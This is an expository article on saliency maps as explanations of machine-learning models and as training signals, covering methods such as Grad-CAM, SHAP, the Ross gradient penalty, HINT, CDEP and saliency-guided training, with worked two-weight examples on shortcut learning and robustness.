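# Saliency maps as explanations and as training signals: effects on robustness and interpretability

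## What a saliency map is, and two ways to use it

A saliency map, also known as an attribution map, gives each part of an input a score for how much that part matters to a machine-learning model's output. The parts are pixels in a photograph, words in a text, or time steps in a recording. Researchers first used these maps to explain trained models. Later they also began using them during training, to get a model to rely more on some parts of its input and less on others. Researchers still disagree about how much this second use achieves.

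An experiment in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) shows why someone might want to use a saliency map in either way. Ross and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, and it classified 96% of the test images correctly. They then added a small grey square to a corner of every image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Accuracy rose to 99.6% on the training images but fell to 55% on the test images. The network had learned a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. A saliency map revealed the shortcut, which was not visible from the training accuracy. On a test image of a 7 that the network classified as a 3, the map gave the square high scores.

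### How to compute the scores

The oldest of the common methods uses the gradient. A classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and outputs the class with the highest one. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights in that approximation are the partial derivatives of the score. This is the argument that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave for the map

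$$M_i = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_{i,k}} \right|$$

The saliency of pixel $i$ is the rate at which the class score changes as the pixel's value changes, ignoring the sign and keeping the largest value among the colour channels $k$. Computing the map requires one backward pass through the network, the same kind of computation that training already performs at every step, and no annotation beyond the class labels. It works on any differentiable model. On the digit images, Ross and colleagues timed it at 0.000045 seconds per map, against about 1.5 seconds for LIME, a sampling method described below. This difference matters much more when computing a map for every training example than when explaining a single prediction.

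The gradient can miss an input's importance because it measures sensitivity at a single point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example: $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though changing $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. The paper's remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. In the example, this gives $x$ the full score of 1. The method takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

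Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) reduce the noise in gradient maps with *SmoothGrad*, which averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images before transformers, runs learned filters across the picture, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responds at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and compute a weight for each:

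$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Here $y^c$ is the score of class $c$ and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid, so the weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average effect of feature map $k$ on the class score. The saliency map $L^c$ is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values in the sum set to zero to show only evidence for the class. Computing the map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Grad-CAM applies to networks with convolutional layers, including ones that write captions or answer questions about pictures. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was only 14 by 14 cells, so the map is blurry and can mark the region of a cat without showing whether the stripes or the ears mattered.

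SHAP comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the $M$ features of an input as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

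where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output one would expect knowing only the features in $S$. So one takes each subset of the other features, asks how much the expected output moves when the value of feature $i$ becomes known too, and forms a weighted average of the answers. The scores have an attractive bookkeeping property: added to the output expected when no feature is known, they give exactly the model's output.

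The number of subsets doubles with every added feature and passes a billion at 30, so in practice people estimate Shapley values. Kernel SHAP samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. Deep SHAP is a faster approximation for neural networks. These estimates commonly assume that features vary independently, which neighbouring pixels do not. For images, users also group pixels into patches first. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, asked for 32 patches per image and sampled 512 subsets of them.

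Two more methods need only the model's outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches off parts of the input at random, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results, giving most weight to the variants closest to the original. Occlusion is simpler. Zeiler and Fergus (2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*) slid a grey square over the image and recorded how far the probability of the correct class dropped at each position.

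These methods can disagree even when the model is easy to understand. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value and so determines the minimum. Shapley values assign half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked out this example, thought that preferring either answer was somewhat subjective. A model therefore has no single true saliency map, and a finding about gradient maps may not hold for SHAP.

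### Explaining a finished model, and training with the map

An explanation is post hoc if someone computes it from a finished model. The computation uses the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, but doesn't change them, so the digit classifier still scores 55% after someone draws its saliency map. Ross and colleagues complained that post hoc tools "cannot correct the problems they reveal", which is right if taken literally. A post hoc map can make a model more robust only if a person acts on what it shows.

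A person can sometimes use saliency maps to find and fix a problem in the training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It reached 82% accuracy at test time. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which gave the researchers a reason to check the gender balance of the training pictures. They found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and trained again. The new model reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The improvement came from the new photographs, and someone who had counted the men and women in the training set could have made the same change without the maps.

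Ribeiro and colleagues got a similar result with people who had no training in machine learning. Their text classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects, because it relied on irrelevant words such as the header word "Posting". Crowd workers saw LIME explanations for ten posts at a time and marked words the classifier should ignore. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier, accuracy on the web pages had risen substantially, though the workers had never seen those pages.

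Saliency-guided training uses the model's own saliency map during training, without a person having to read it. The map either becomes part of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, or determines how the training inputs are altered. For the digits, Ross and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the size of the gradient inside the grey square. Their version needs an annotation mask (also called a rationale), which marks the parts of each input that should or should not matter. Other versions work without one. In either case, the weights differ from those that ordinary training would have produced, and the predictions may differ too.

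The two uses are easy to confuse when the same kind of map is then computed from the changed model. Before guided training, a map with low scores on the corner is some evidence that the classifier does not depend on the corner. After training that penalised high scores there, the same map is much weaker evidence, because low scores reduce the penalty whether or not the classifier has stopped depending on the corner. The classifier may now depend on the digit, or its output may still depend on the square while the gradient there is zero, as it is on the flat stretch of Sundararajan and colleagues' function.

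### What "better" can mean

A claim that guided training improves a model can refer to at least five outcomes. Two of them concern the model's predictions and can be measured without a saliency map.

Robustness to distribution shift is the accuracy a model keeps when the test data differ from the training data, such as when a shortcut stops working. The fall from 96% to 55% on the digits is a failure of this kind. Adversarial robustness is the accuracy a model keeps when someone makes small, often invisible changes to the input to cause errors. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) pursues the two aims in separate chapters with different penalties. For confounded data, it penalizes gradients in marked regions, and for adversarial attacks, it uses a penalty that encourages simple explanations overall. Success at the first aim does not imply success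 at the second, since a digit classifier that no longer depends on the grey square might still fail when an attacker slightly alters the strokes.

The remaining outcomes are properties of the map. Plausibility is how well the map agrees with what people think should matter. Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how well it agrees with what the model's output actually depends on. The distinction is old, but authors still confuse the two, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model, which may be worse than no explanation.

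They also invented a heat map that is plausible but not faithful. In their example, an explanation system for a text classifier highlights random content words whenever the classifier is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions that come with sensible-looking highlights, and would make better decisions as a result. Yet the highlights carry no information about which words the classifier used, so an explanation's usefulness to people does not establish that it is faithful either.

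For the reverse case, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. The LIME map for a misclassified husky highlights the snow. The map is implausible because snow is no way to recognise a wolf, but it correctly shows what the classifier used. Its implausibility also helped reveal the flaw. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who named snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. If someone had changed the map to highlight the dog without changing the classifier, the students would have lost this warning.

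Stability, the last of the five, is how little the map changes when the input or the trained model changes slightly. Raw gradient maps can do badly here. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image a very short way in a random direction. A person could see no difference, and the network classified every image along the path correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel still varied widely. Jacovi and Goldberg note that stability tests commonly assume a faithful method should give similar explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. This assumption is reasonable but can mislead, because if the network really does fluctuate at small scales, a map that fluctuates with it is accurate. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the noise in gradient maps reflects something true about the network.

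A saliency map can also stay stable when the model's prediction becomes wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network assigned more than 99.99% probability to "airliner". The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" (the dog) and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals.

### Two basic measurements

Accuracy under distribution shift and adversarial attack is simple to measure given the test data. Saliency maps are harder to evaluate, and most studies use some form of two measurements, one for plausibility and one for faithfulness.

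The first is overlap with an annotation mask. One version converts the map into a yes-or-no region by keeping only the pixels above some threshold, and then computes intersection over union: the number of pixels in both the region and the mask, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the mask has 100 pixels, the region has 80 and they share 60, the result is 60/120, or 0.5. The answer depends on the threshold, so Dembinsky and colleagues compute it at 101 thresholds and take the area under the resulting curve. Another version needs no threshold. It is the share of the total saliency that lies inside the mask,

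$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{mask}} |M_i|}{\sum_i |M_i|}$$

which Dembinsky and colleagues call Importance Mass. A reader should compare this number with the size of the mask, because a uniform map that carries no information at all scores 0.4 if the mask covers 40% of the image. A third and cruder version, the pointing game, only checks whether the single highest-scoring pixel falls on the object.

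All of these measure plausibility. A low score can mean that the explanation method is poor, or that the method is good but the model depends, sometimes rightly, on something outside the mask. Sundararajan and colleagues show a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf under the insect also receives high scores, and the leaf may well be real evidence. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgements and human labels kept out of any test of faithfulness.

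The second measurement, the deletion test, uses no human labels. It removes pixels step by step, starting with the highest-scoring ones, usually by painting them over with a neutral value, and records the model's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should drop sharply early on. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) used an early form of the test, with image regions in place of single pixels. *RISE* (2018) plots the probability of the class against the amount removed and takes the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. It also uses an insertion test, which adds pixels in order of score, and where a faster rise is better. Dembinsky and colleagues run the deletion test in both orders. They reward a map when the prediction is lost quickly with the highest-scoring pixels removed first and lasts long with the lowest-scoring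 pixels removed first. They track the class the model predicted, whether or not it was correct, so the test also covers the model's mistakes.

Deletion has a flaw that its users recognized early on. A photograph with a few hundred pixels painted over looks like nothing in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the output may fall for that reason alone. The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as still an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Every test is therefore a proxy with its own assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models.

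The two measurements can disagree when a model has learned a shortcut. Suppose a map of the digit classifier puts nearly all its saliency on the grey square. Its overlap with a mask of the digit is close to zero, but its deletion score may be excellent, because painting over those 16 pixels, about 2% of the image, removes the cue that the output depends on. Dembinsky and colleagues found this in their own experiments, where maps of unguided models could score high on fidelity because they marked the coloured patch that the model was using.

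## How saliency enters training

When a saliency map of the digit classifier marks the grey square, the map is right and it is the classifier that needs to change. Most methods of saliency-guided training try to change it by adding a term to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \Omega(\Phi(\theta, X))$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. $\Phi$ is the set of saliency maps for the training inputs $X$, $\Omega$ is a penalty on those maps, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The notation follows *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019), which calls $\Omega$ an attribution prior. Methods differ in the kind of map they use, what they compare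 it with, and whether a person must first mark the inputs. Some related methods have no $\Omega$ and alter the training inputs instead.

### Penalising gradients in marked regions

The penalty that Ross and colleagues put on the grey squares needs an annotation matrix $A$, with a row for each training example and a column for each input feature. The entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ ought to be irrelevant for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The full loss is

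$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \left( A_{nd} \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the cross-entropy. The last is a standard penalty on large weights. The middle term is the attribution constraint, and it enters one training update like this:

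1. Run a batch of images through the network and compute the cross-entropy.
2. Run a backward pass to the pixels, which gives the gradient of the summed log-probabilities for every image.
3. Keep only the gradients that $A$ marks, square them and add them up.
4. Differentiate the whole loss with respect to the weights, including the part that came out of step 2, and move the weights a small step downhill.

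Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients in the relevant regions because gradients should be small far from the decision boundary, even for features that matter, and the right size isn't known in advance. They used log-probabilities because these worked best in practice, and summed over the classes because this was slightly more stable than using only the predicted class. They made the penalty soft because annotators make mistakes. A marked feature stays in the input, and the network can still use it, but doing so increases the penalty. A row of zeros in $A$ adds nothing to the loss, so annotators can mark only some of the examples.

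If every entry of $A$ is 1, the penalty no longer depends on anyone's knowledge of the task. Ross shows that this case, with only the predicted class counted, recovers double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1992 to improve generalisation. Ross's version with cross-entropy minimises

$$H(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_x H(y, \hat{y}) \right\|_2^2$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy. It discourages any small change of the input from changing the loss much. Ross used it against adversarial attacks.

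GradMask is a medical variant. Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, start from a segmentation, an outline of the lesion in a scan, and penalise the gradient everywhere outside it. Their simpler loss uses the gradient of the "unhealthy" output alone. The version they tested, which they call contrast, uses the difference between the two outputs before conversion to probabilities:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \left\| \frac{\partial\, |\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_0|}{\partial x} \cdot (1 - x_{\text{seg}}) \right\|_2$$

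The mask $x_{\text{seg}}$ is 1 inside the lesion. The rationale for contrasting the two outputs is that a background pixel that raises both equally does not harm the diagnosis. This form works only for two classes.

### An example with two weights

A model with two inputs is enough to show what these penalties do. It outputs the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ of the positive class, with $z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The real feature is $x_1$ and the shortcut is $x_2$. Both equal 1 in every positive training example and −1 in every negative one. By symmetry, the numbers below are the same for either class.

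Weights $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$ both give a positive example the logit $z = 3$, a probability of 0.953 and a cross-entropy of 0.049. More training data of this kind cannot separate them. If the shortcut fails and a positive example has $x_2 = -1$, the first model computes $1 - 2 = -1$ and gets the example wrong, while the second still computes 3.

The Ross penalty does separate them. For two classes the summed log-probability is $\log p + \log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $w_2(1 - 2p)$. With $x_2$ marked as irrelevant, the penalty is

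$$\left( 2 \times (1 - 2 \times 0.953) \right)^2 \approx 3.28$$

for the first model and 0 for the second.

At $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 2)$, the cross-entropy gradient favors increasing both weights, with a magnitude of 0.047 for each. The penalty gradient favors decreasing them, with a magnitude of 3.93 for $w_2$ and 0.65 for $w_1$. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, one update moves the weights to about $(0.94, 1.61)$, lowers the penalty to 1.90 and raises the cross-entropy to 0.075. Most of the change is in $w_2$, as intended. The weight on the real feature, $w_1$, also falls because making the model less confident reduces the penalty by moving the factor $(1 - 2p)$ toward zero. At $p = 0.5$ the penalty is zero whatever the value of $w_2$.

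GradMask's contrast penalty has no such factor. If the difference between the two outputs is $z$, the penalty is $|w_2|$, which is 2 for the first model and 0 for the second. Double backpropagation's penalty is $(1-p)^2 (w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, about 0.011 for $(1, 2)$ and 0.020 for $(3, 0)$, so it slightly favours the model that uses the shortcut. A uniform penalty is lower when the weight is spread over several features, and it contains no information about which of them will fail.

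### Matching the map to a human ranking

Some methods use masks to show the network which regions to ignore, while others start from what people looked at. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) addresses visual question answering, in which a network answers questions about a picture. Such networks often answer from the question alone, for instance "yellow" whenever someone asks about the colour of bananas.

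HINT, short for Human Importance-aware Network Tuning, begins with a trained network that divides the picture into regions, each with its own vector of features. For each region $k$, a human attention map gives the score

$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}(k)}{E_{\text{in}}(k) + E_{\text{out}}(k)}$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the average human attention inside and outside the region. The network's own score for a region extends Grad-CAM from grid cells to regions: it is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features, summed over those features. Human scores lie between 0 and 1 and the network's have no bounds, so the loss compares only the order:

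$$L = \sum_{(r', r) \in S} \left| \alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r \right| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

$S$ is the set of region pairs that the network ranks differently from people, and $\alpha$ is the network's score for a region. If people score three regions 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 while the network scores them 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2, only the first two are in the wrong order, and that pair adds 0.3 to the loss. The update changes the weights to close this gap, which requires differentiating through a gradient, as in the Ross penalty. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the task loss, and its value was 10 for question answering.

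A network can lower this ranking loss without reordering anything by shrinking all its gradients together. Selvaraju and colleagues include the task loss to preserve accuracy, but it also limits this shrinking, because a network with no gradients cannot answer questions about pictures. Researchers later disputed how much of HINT's benefit comes from the human ranking.

Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the same ranking loss to the attention weights that these networks already compute over image regions, but found it ineffective at reducing the reliance on language. The layers after the attention step can produce an answer without using the image, even when the attention falls on the right regions. The gradient, unlike the attention weights, also depends on those layers.

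*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) replaces the ranking with a cosine similarity, which rewards the map for aligning with the human scores regardless of its scale. It also penalizes the total saliency of unimportant regions, after rescaling each map to unit length. Ying, Hase and Bansal tried several kinds of map with comparable computing budgets, including versions of SHAP they had made differentiable, and the plain gradient worked best.

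### Priors about the shape of the map, and a penalty without gradients

Erion and colleagues do away with target values for individual features. Their penalties describe what a sensible map looks like in general. For images, neighbouring pixels should have similar scores:

$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_{i,j} |\phi_{i+1,j} - \phi_{i,j}| + |\phi_{i,j+1} - \phi_{i,j}|$$

where $\phi_{i,j}$ is the score of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and the penalty adds up over all training images. For predicting how cancer cells respond to drugs from the activity of their genes, they penalise differences between the average scores of genes that interact in a biological network. For predicting deaths from medical records, they reward a high Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, so that a few features take most of the saliency.

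The pixel penalty has the same loophole as HINT's loss. Multiplying every score by a tiny number makes the map almost perfectly smooth and can leave every prediction unchanged. Erion and colleagues therefore divide each map by its standard deviation before measuring its smoothness.

They also wanted a better map than the raw gradient. Integrated gradients are too slow to recompute for every example at every step: Erion and colleagues cite an earlier attempt in which training took up to 30 times as long as usual. Their alternative, expected gradients, averages over baselines drawn from the training data:

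$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\, \alpha} \left[ (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

To estimate the saliency map, one draws another training example $x'$ and a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, mixes the two inputs in proportion $\alpha$, and takes the gradient at the mixture. A single draw per example gives a poor map, but the errors average out over thousands of updates, and one draw was enough to train the paper's image models. The other examples in the batch can serve as the baselines, so there is no additional data to load.

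Contextual decomposition gets a score without any gradient. It splits the outputs $g(x)$ before conversion to probabilities into two parts,

$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$$

where $\beta$ is the contribution of a chosen group of features and $\gamma$ is everything else. In the two-weight model at $(1, 2)$, the contribution of $x_2$ is 2 and the rest is 1. A deep network needs a splitting rule for each type of layer, and the computation carries both parts forward from one layer to the next. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, turn the method into a training loss, CDEP:

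$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{S} \left\| \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S} \right\|_1$$

where $t_{i,S}$ is the desired contribution of the feature group $S$ in example $i$, usually zero, and a softmax first puts the contributions on a probability scale.

Because $S$ can be any group, the user can penalise single pixels without penalising combinations of them. Rieger and colleagues used this on digits whose colour revealed the class. A single pixel carries colour but no shape, so they penalised the contributions of randomly sampled single pixels. A mask of regions cannot penalise colour without also penalising shape, because the digits' strokes carry both.

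### The SGT procedure

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, need neither masks nor a prior about shape. Their aim was cleaner saliency maps at the same accuracy, and robustness to shortcuts was not part of it. They reasoned that if a gradient map is faithful, irrelevant features should have gradients near zero, and they train the network to make this so. For each batch $X$, the SGT procedure does the following:

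1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input.
2. Sort the features by gradient and pick the lowest $k$.
3. Replace those $k$ features with random values from the feature's range, which gives an altered input $\tilde{X}$.
4. Run both $X$ and $\tilde{X}$ through the network.
5. Compute the loss below, and update the weights.

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(f(X), y) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\left( f(X) \,\|\, f(\tilde{X}) \right)$$

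The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_k P_k \log (P_k / Q_k)$ measures how far one set of class probabilities differs from another and is zero when they match. The network must therefore give nearly the same answer after its least salient features are replaced with noise. It is unclear from the printed algorithm whether the gradients are sorted by signed value or by magnitude. The argument about values near zero only makes sense for magnitudes, since a strongly negative gradient also indicates an influential feature.

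Ismail and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 in all their experiments. They masked half of the features in images, which for a handwritten digit means 392 of 784 pixels. For text, they masked 60% for film reviews, 70% for sentence pairs and 80% for fact-checking. For artificial time series, the share ranged from 2% to 80%. Random replacement suits pixels better than words. They tried five ways of masking text, including deletion and random words from the vocabulary. The best method replaced each low-scoring word with the nearest high-scoring word before it.

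The two-weight example shows that the procedure can increase a model's dependence on a shortcut. At $(1, 2)$ the real feature, $x_1$, has the smaller gradient, so the procedure replaces it. If the random value is −1, the logit drops from 3 to 1, the probability drops from 0.953 to 0.731, and the divergence is 0.17. Lowering $w_1$ reduces the divergence but makes the model depend more on the shortcut. At $(3, 0)$ the procedure replaces $x_2$ and the divergence is zero, but it is also zero at $(0, 3)$, where the model uses only the shortcut. The loss favors dependence on few features, and the network's current gradients determine which ones, so the procedure does not penalize a shortcut that the network learns first.

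In an Alignment Forum roundup of papers, Quintin describes other researchers' methods that build on the same idea. Saliency-guided Q-networks learn to control a simulated body from camera images. The part of the network that estimates future reward must depend only on high-saliency pixels, and the network must also predict its own saliency scores. Another method masks the low-saliency parts of chest X-rays, adds an adversarial perturbation to what is left, and penalises any difference between the resulting prediction and the one for the clean image.

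### The same masks without a loss on the map

An annotation mask can also guide training without a saliency map. The simplest form of rationale-based augmentation removes usable information from the background of training images. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) keep the pixels inside the mask and shuffle those outside it, in a new order each time the network sees the image. Shuffling destroys shapes in the background but preserves its overall brightness, and the changing order leaves no fixed pattern for the network to learn. At test time, the network sees unshuffled images.

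In the two-weight model, augmentation amounts to giving $x_2$ a random sign. The cross-entropy now distinguishes weights that rely on the shortcut from weights that don't. On a positive example with $x_2 = -1$, it is 1.31 for weights $(1, 2)$ and 0.049 for $(3, 0)$, so ordinary training will remove the shortcut. The choice of replacement matters, though. If $x_2$ is set to 0 in every training example, the gradient for $w_2$ is also 0, so $w_2$ keeps its initial value and the model still applies it to the shortcut at test time.

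ActDiff, also from Viviano and colleagues, uses both versions of the image in the same update:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \left\| o_l(x_{\text{masked}}) - o_l(x) \right\|_2$$

Here $o_l$ is the output of layer $l$ before its activation function. In the experiments, this layer was near the end of an 18-layer network. The update runs the original and shuffled images through the network, measures the distance between their internal representations, and adds that distance to the classification loss. To reduce the distance, the network must represent an image similarly whether or not its background is intact. A related method trains a second network to tell the two representations apart, and trains the classifier to make them indistinguishable to that network.

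Ying and colleagues combine both approaches in a single loss, VISFIS. Two of its terms supervise the saliency map. Another rewards the correct answer when only the important regions are visible, and another rewards a uniform prediction when only the unimportant ones are. They hide a region by replacing its features with −1s. Because the last two terms don't involve the map, an improvement from the full VISFIS loss is not by itself evidence that supervising saliency maps helps.

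ActDiff and the Ross penalty can use the same masks, so comparing them helps test whether the saliency map matters. If both improve accuracy on shifted data, the masks were useful and the saliency map may not have been needed. If only the Ross penalty improves accuracy, the saliency map contributed to the gain. Comparing the Ross penalty only with ordinary training cannot separate the effect of the map from the effect of the masks.

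### What one update costs

Lowering a penalty on the input gradient requires the derivative of that gradient with respect to each weight, which is a second derivative. In the two-weight model, the map's entry for $x_2$ is $w_2(1 - 2p)$, and its derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $-2 w_2\, p(1-p)$. The factor $p(1-p)$ comes from differentiating the $p$ that the first derivative introduced. In a deep network, computing the input gradient takes a full backward pass, so the software has to store that pass and differentiate through it.

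Rieger and colleagues identify two drawbacks of gradient penalties. Every component must be twice differentiable, and even the simplest penalty more than doubles the memory needed for a given batch. When they ran the Ross penalty on skin photographs, memory limited them to batches of 16, a higher learning rate made the loss overflow, and they could not search widely for good settings. The penalty did badly in that comparison, possibly in part because of these constraints.

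CDEP avoids second derivatives because it computes its scores in the forward pass. This helps most when one freezes the early layers of a trained network and trains only the last few, since gradients then don't have to be propagated back to the pixels. When training the whole network on small digit images, Rieger and colleagues found that CDEP used similar time and memory to the gradient methods. They also reported that expected gradients needed too much time and memory to run on the skin photographs. Erion and colleagues reply that the reported gap came from errors in the re-implementation of expected gradients, their method, and that it is often faster than CDEP.

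| Method | Annotation | Loss on the map | Extra work in each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross penalty, GradMask | mask | yes | gradient at the input, second derivatives |
| HINT | human attention | yes | gradient at the regions, second derivatives |
| Expected-gradients priors | none for the priors above | yes | gradient at a mixed input, second derivatives |
| CDEP | mask or rule | yes | a decomposition alongside the forward pass |
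| SGT procedure | none | no, the map selects what to replace | gradient at the input, a pass on the altered input |
| ActDiff | mask | no | a pass on the shuffled input |
| Training on shuffled backgrounds | mask | no | the shuffling |

The SGT procedure needs no second derivatives, because it uses gradients only to choose which features to replace, and their values never enter the loss. It is still slower than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Ismail and colleagues report that an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes about 24 seconds with ordinary training and 75 seconds with SGT on the same graphics card. Ordinary training took 118 epochs on average and SGT took 124, so the total time rises from about 47 minutes to 155. Memory use doubles, since the altered batch must be stored with the original. Applying SGT to a network that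 has already had ordinary training takes about 70 epochs, which saves time if such a network is available.

### Where the annotations come from

The most expensive source of saliency maps is a person who marks each input. For HINT, Selvaraju and colleagues used maps from an earlier study in which people saw a blurred picture and a question, and sharpened parts of the picture until they could answer. These maps cover 40,554 picture-question pairs, about 6% of the dataset. No such maps existed for captioning, so the researchers reused object outlines from the COCO image collection and linked 830 words to its 80 object categories. An outline of a dog shows where the dog is, which is not quite the same as where a person would look to write the caption.

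Marking irrelevant features with a rule takes less work than marking them by hand. In a public collection of skin photographs, about half of the benign cases show a coloured patch and none of the cancers do. Rieger and colleagues split each picture into segments by colour and marked those that differed clearly from typical Caucasian skin. This rule is specific to one skin tone and would need changing for other patients. For film reviews, they listed gendered words. Viviano and colleagues used a single circular mask to exclude the edges of chest X-rays, because X-rays from two hospitals differed there. All these rules depend on someone having already identified the shortcut.

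A small number of annotations can be enough. Ross and colleagues built 5-by-5-pixel images in which two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row, each predict the class perfectly. Without annotations, networks always learned the corner rule. Switching them to the top-row rule took annotation masks on roughly 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 masks were enough when every batch included annotated examples.

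If nobody knows what the shortcut is, Ross and colleagues suggest using one network's saliency map as the mask for the next. In their find-another-explanation method, they train a network normally, mark every input feature whose gradient is at least 0.67 times the largest, and train a new network with a penalty on the marked features. They repeat this until accuracy falls or the maps stop changing. An expert then reviews the resulting networks and chooses one.

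This method fails on the two-weight data. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in training, ordinary training from zero gives them equal weights, so the first map marks both and the second network has no features left to use. Ross met the same problem with two classes in opposite quadrants of a plane, and solved it by training several networks at once and penalising the squared cosine similarity between their gradients. That similarity is zero for models with weights $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, so the pair would separate the real feature from the shortcut, but the expert would still have to say which was which.

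### Choosing the penalty weight

Practitioners normally choose a setting like $\lambda$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on validation data, which are held back from training. This can fail when the training data contain a shortcut, because the validation data usually come from the same source and contain the same shortcut. In the two-weight example, weights $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$ have identical validation accuracy. A penalty strong enough to remove the shortcut doesn't improve validation accuracy, and if it lowers that accuracy at all, practitioners using this method will tend to set the penalty to zero.

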